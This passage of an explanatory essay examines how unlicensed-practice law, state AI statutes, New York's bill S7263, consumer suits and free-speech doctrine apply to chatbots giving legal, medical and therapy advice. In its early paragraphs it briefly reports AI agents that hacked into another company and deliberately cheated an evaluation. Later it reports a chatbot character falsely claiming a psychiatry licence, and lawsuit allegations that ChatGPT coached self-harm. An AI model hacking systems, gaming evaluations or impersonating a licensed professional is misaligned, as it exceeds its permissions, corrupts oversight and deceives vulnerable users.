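In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. In a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that the chatbot isn't a person and applies no "legal knowledge or skill". Illinois courts decide what counts as legal practice largely by whether the work takes legal knowledge and skill. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. On the other two claims, it argued that a system that predicts the next words in a text cannot have the knowledge or intent the law requires.

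According to Kalish, the insurer replied that OpenAI is the defendant and has to answer for its tool as a manufacturer answers for a product. The insurer argued that the intent lay in how OpenAI trained the model, and alleged that the company knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as deliberately cheating an evaluation, which fits poorly with its description of ChatGPT as a predictor of words.

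Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's legal help but denies that it gives legal advice. Those positions are partly compatible, since a book of legal forms can be useful without having any intentions. But a book offers every reader the same forms, whereas the insurer says ChatGPT matched Dela Torre's story to two of the grounds on which federal courts may reopen a case and wrote arguments to fit. That is closer to the bankruptcy website, which made legal choices for a particular person.

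The claim that ChatGPT induced Dela Torre to break the settlement looks weaker. According to the insurer's own chronology, she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, then began using ChatGPT for legal help four days later. ChatGPT may have made the attempt possible, but she had already thought of it.

The unlicensed-practice claim is also unusual because the plaintiff is Dela Torre's opponent. The Illinois court in 1841 wanted to protect litigants who rely on unqualified helpers, but Dela Torre, who relied on ChatGPT, has called it a tool designed for people like her. If the court granted the order, everyone in Illinois could lose ChatGPT's help with legal problems, including people with good claims.

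The insurer relied on the Illinois Attorney Act, which bars any unlicensed "person" from practising law. Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious fit, but the insurer did not plead it. The fact that ChatGPT is not a person would have mattered less under that ban, because OpenAI is a corporation. The insurer would still have had to show that ChatGPT's answers were legal services.

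Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is really a product liability case. A court could then ask whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT safely, without deciding whether software can practise law. But Illinois generally does not let people sue a product's maker in tort for purely financial losses, and the insurer's main loss is its legal bills. Someone whom a chatbot had talked out of going to hospital would have a better claim.

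The suit was still pending on 9 October 2026.

### A chatbot with a false licence number

Unlicensed-practice law is easier to apply when a chatbot claims to hold a licence. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users can create and chat with characters. The state accuses the company of practising medicine without authorisation and asks a court to order an immediate stop (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character AI Over Fake Medical Claim*).

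Michigan Public (2026) describes a character called "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient". A state investigator told it about feeling sad and empty, then asked if it could assess whether medication might help. According to the lawsuit, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor", claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number.

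Proving that a licence number is false is much easier than proving that information has become medical advice. A company can also stop such false claims without removing health information from its product. But because users can write the characters, Character.AI may argue that it did not make the claims.

### New York's S7263

The New York State Bar Association's October guidelines include one on public-facing AI systems, Guideline 10A, but they concern lawyers' use of AI and do not bind technology companies. A state senate bill, S7263, would bind them. The original version is New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). Its sponsors rewrote it in May 2026, and the two versions are very different.

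| | Original text, April 2025 | Amended text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may not do | Let a chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensee may give | Knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who can sue | Anyone who suffered damage | The attorney general |
| What the company can lose | Actual damages, plus legal fees if it acted wilfully | Up to $15,000 a day |
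| Telling users that the chatbot is not human | No defence | No defence |
| Users who deliberately defeat the safeguards | No exception | The company is not liable |
| Developers that license their technology to another company | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the original text, a provider would have taken a risk by letting its chatbot tell Rosa whether $6,000 was a fair offer, even if the chatbot had made clear it was not a lawyer. If she had lost money by following the advice, she could have sued.

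The law firm Dechert noted that this version covered many professions and let users sue directly, so it could expose some companies to more liability than other states' laws. The amount of added liability would have depended on the courts. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* identifies the meanings of "substantive" and "practice" as open questions.

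In January 2026, the New York State Bar Association's AI committee gave the original bill qualified support. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which speaks only for the committee and not the whole association, agreed that companies should be liable when their chatbots do something that would be unlawful professional practice if a person did it. But it raised "significant concerns" about applying one rule to fields as different as optometry, land surveying and architecture. The committee preferred to go profession by profession, starting where the public's health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

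The lawyer Oliver Roberts went further in March, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the sponsors had presented a broad restriction on speech as a ban on impersonation. The bill did not define a "substantive" answer or specify whether a company "permits" an answer it tried to prevent. Roberts expected providers to switch off anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most. Mondaq's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* predicts that the bill might do more to expand litigation than to curb unlicensed practice.

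Roberts also objected to the exemption for developers, which he thought would cover the makers of models such as ChatGPT. He was only partly right, because OpenAI runs the ChatGPT service itself and the bill would apply to it there. OpenAI would be exempt when another company builds a chatbot on its model. The exemption is still a weakness, because the developer often has the most control over how the model behaves and could correct an error for every chatbot built on it.

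Roberts proposed a narrow law against false claims of licensure, and the May amendment comes close to that. The New York State Senate text now applies only when a company knowingly permits the impersonation. The bill treats every company as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise, but not as knowing what each of its chatbots claims to be. A company whose users invent thousands of characters could therefore say that it did not know about "Emilie". The bill would have the attorney general run a complaints website, and the company could no longer say this once the office had forwarded it a complaint about the character.

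A company that let an impersonation continue for a year could owe about $5.5 million, but the bill has not passed. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the bill returned to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, as it had in June 2025, while the Assembly's version reached its third reading on 1 June. The legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

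### State laws already in force

Other states have passed narrower laws, mostly on mental health.

| State and year | Field | What a company may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy | Offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |
| Nevada, 2025 | Mental health care | Claim that an AI system can provide such care, or offer one programmed to provide it |
| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Hide that the chatbot is AI, or sell users' identifiable health information |
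| California, 2025 | Health care | Use titles, phrases or features suggesting that a licensed human is giving the advice |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Mental health care | Advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional |

These laws differ most on chatbots that do a therapist's work but openly disclose that they are machines. Illinois forbids them, and Nevada does too if the company programmed them for that purpose. Utah allows them with conditions. The California and Tennessee laws concern what the company claims or implies, so they largely don't cover chatbots that are presented honestly.

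Illinois also regulates the therapists, who may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions independently. The same statute bars the company from offering the chatbot as a therapist. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's maximum is $15,000.

Utah's approach is closer to North Carolina's bargain with document websites. A company has a defence against certain charges if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must show, among other things, that licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot and that the company tests and monitors it. This gives the company a reason to build professional judgement into the product before anyone complains.

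All of these laws are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Nevada's ban on products programmed for mental health care probably does not cover an assistant designed for writing emails and code, even if someone discusses depression with it every night. A company can also relabel a therapy app as a wellness app. The Illinois regulator would then have to show that the conversations amounted to therapy, which is the kind of question that makes *Nippon Life* difficult.

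New York avoided that question in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The law bars companion chatbots from about a dozen kinds of behaviour with users under 18, whatever their makers call the product. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data and a shutdown of the chatbot. The law takes effect on 1 January.

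A company can test whether a model flatters users or claims to be human, much as a law firm can test whether its agent stops for approval. But the terms are still imprecise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". A chatbot that praises a child's correct math answer presumably doesn't break the law, but the company has to decide how much praise is too much.

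### Licensing the company

A regulator could also admit the company to the profession, with duties attached. The Solicitors Regulation Authority did this in England in 2025 when it authorised Garfield, a law firm that delivers its services through AI. Garfield helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

The regulator checked how the firm would review the quality of its work, protect client information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval for each step, like the approval gates a careful lawyer would set on an agent. It is not allowed to suggest case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high. Named solicitors at the firm are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

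Garfield's clients therefore get many of the protections that Rosa loses when she uses a chatbot, including a regulator to complain to. The regulator also decided some of the product's features before customers used it, whereas an American ethics committee can only advise lawyers about products that already exist.

But this works only for companies that want authorisation. English law reserves a few activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people and firms, but general legal advice is not one of them. OpenAI can therefore let ChatGPT advise an English shopkeeper about an unpaid invoice without authorisation, while Garfield bears the cost of regulation. Authorisation may help Garfield win customers who want the extra protection, but it doesn't protect people who choose the unregulated product.

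American states reserve legal advice for lawyers, and most also forbid non-lawyers to own law firms, so a technology company usually can't obtain a licence even if it wants one. Arizona dropped its ownership ban in 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners, provided each firm has a compliance lawyer.

In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the court relaxes the ownership ban and the rules on unlicensed practice for approved companies. The sandbox can include software that operates without a lawyer. Participants report data on their services and on complaints, and the court's office can suspend them. The court first approved the sandbox for two years and later extended it to seven. Washington's Supreme Court approved a similar pilot in December 2024.

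These trials let a regulator observe harm that would otherwise stay private, much as Utah's separate pilot for AI prescriptions lets the state see how often physicians disagree with the software. A sandbox office can follow a few dozen companies that each do one kind of legal work, but a general chatbot answers questions about every area of law in every state, and it would be hard to say which of those services the office had approved.

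### Consumer protection suits

Consumer protection law already applies to every AI provider, whether or not its chatbot practises a profession. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, states that no law has an exemption for AI.

The FTC used this law against DoNotPay after the law firm's private suit failed. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one. In 2025 it finalised an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service works like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The agency did not need to decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. But DoNotPay could comply by changing its advertisements without improving its documents.

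State attorneys general are now suing to change how a chatbot behaves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, asking a court to stop the company from presenting ChatGPT as safe and to find that it had breached a duty of care to consumers. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts.

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, will keep improving them, and wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

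Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Such suits can lead companies to change their products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

The medical allegation shows the limits of this route. A physician can face discipline for advice that falls below the accepted standard of care, but to prove deception, a state has to show that OpenAI misled people about the product, for example by making it seem safer than it was. OpenAI can answer that it tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice. A disclaimer does not always defeat a deception claim, because courts also consider the overall impression a company gives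 its customers. But if OpenAI had described the risks accurately and prominently, the claim would fail even if the medical advice had been just as bad. The states would then have to argue that the product was unfair, and unfairness is harder to define than deception.

A settlement could still set detailed duties, such as referring people with certain symptoms to emergency services or submitting to regular audits. It would bind only OpenAI, though, and competitors would take on the same duties only voluntarily or through lawsuits of their own.

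### Free-speech limits

Advice consists of words, so a company facing any of these duties may invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The Supreme Court has strengthened that argument. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to treat speech by professionals as a separate category with less protection. States may still regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring surgeons to obtain informed consent. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, because the state was regulating what she said to clients, not merely her conduct.

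Lower courts disagree about how this applies to advice from people who lack a required licence or skip a required procedure. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for a veterinarian whom Texas had disciplined for giving online advice about animals he had not examined. The Second Circuit was more favourable to New York in *Upsolve v. James* (2025). Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people without law licences to give free advice to defendants in debt cases, and a trial judge had blocked the state from enforcing its unlicensed-practice law against them. The appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back for review under a less demanding test, which requires the state to show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

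The original S7263 might have been hard to defend even under that test. It covered any "substantive" answer, right or wrong, even if users were told they were talking to a chatbot. New York could have defended it more easily for questions about stopping heart medication than for questions about how to answer an eviction notice. The amended version is much safer because the First Amendment gives little protection to a business that lies about its credentials.

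It is also unclear whose speech a chatbot's answer is. In a 2025 case about the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if companies lose the argument that such output is protected, their users may have a right to receive information, and a ban on answering legal questions would affect those users directly.

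Required warnings raise a different issue because the state would be making a company speak. Courts usually accept this for factual and uncontroversial information in commercial settings. In November 2026, however, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required warnings about the accuracy of AI systems. Such a warning should be easier to defend in court than a ban on advice, since the user can still read the answer. But in *NIFLA*, the Court objected to a required notice partly because of its type size and language requirements. Both versions of S7263 would require a notice at least as large as the largest other text on the website, a rule that the state bar's committee said was likely to be impracticable.

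### Protecting the public or the profession's income

Roberts warned that the original S7263 could be "a windfall for lawyers". Critics have said much the same about unlicensed-practice law for decades, and some evidence supports them. In a 1981 study of how bars enforced these laws, the law professor Deborah Rhode found that only about 2% of the matters they handled both came from a customer's complaint and involved a specific injury to a customer.

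Medicine and dentistry have similar conflicts. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told beauty salons and other businesses to stop offering teeth whitening. Dentists had complained to the board about these businesses, mostly about their low prices and seldom about harm. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is not automatically exempt from antitrust law when it acts without real state supervision. A board of physicians that ordered a chatbot off the market could face the same objection.

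Defenders of these laws can reply that complaints are a poor measure of harm because, as with breaches of confidentiality, the people harmed may never find out. Customers also can't easily judge an adviser's competence in advance, which is the main justification for licensing. The states that acted first on AI regulated its use in therapy, where users may be suicidal, and left legal advice alone, which suggests that lawmakers so far haven't been trying to protect lawyers' fees.

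The charge is more convincing against some rules than others. A ban on false credentials doesn't burden honest competitors and gives lawyers little except protection against fraud. A ban on substantive advice removes a cheap competitor whether or not its advice is good. It may prevent a serious mistake by someone who would otherwise have paid a lawyer, but it also takes help away from the many people who can't afford one, without replacing it. A legislature that wants such a ban should therefore have evidence that the advice does those people more harm than good.

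It also matters who enforces the rule. The amended S7263 gives enforcement to the attorney general instead of the profession. An attorney general answers to voters, most of whom buy professional services rather than sell them, whereas a bar committee consists largely of lawyers. The bill's complaints website could also provide some of the missing evidence, if the attorney general published how many complaints came from people misled by a chatbot and how many from professionals who compete with it.
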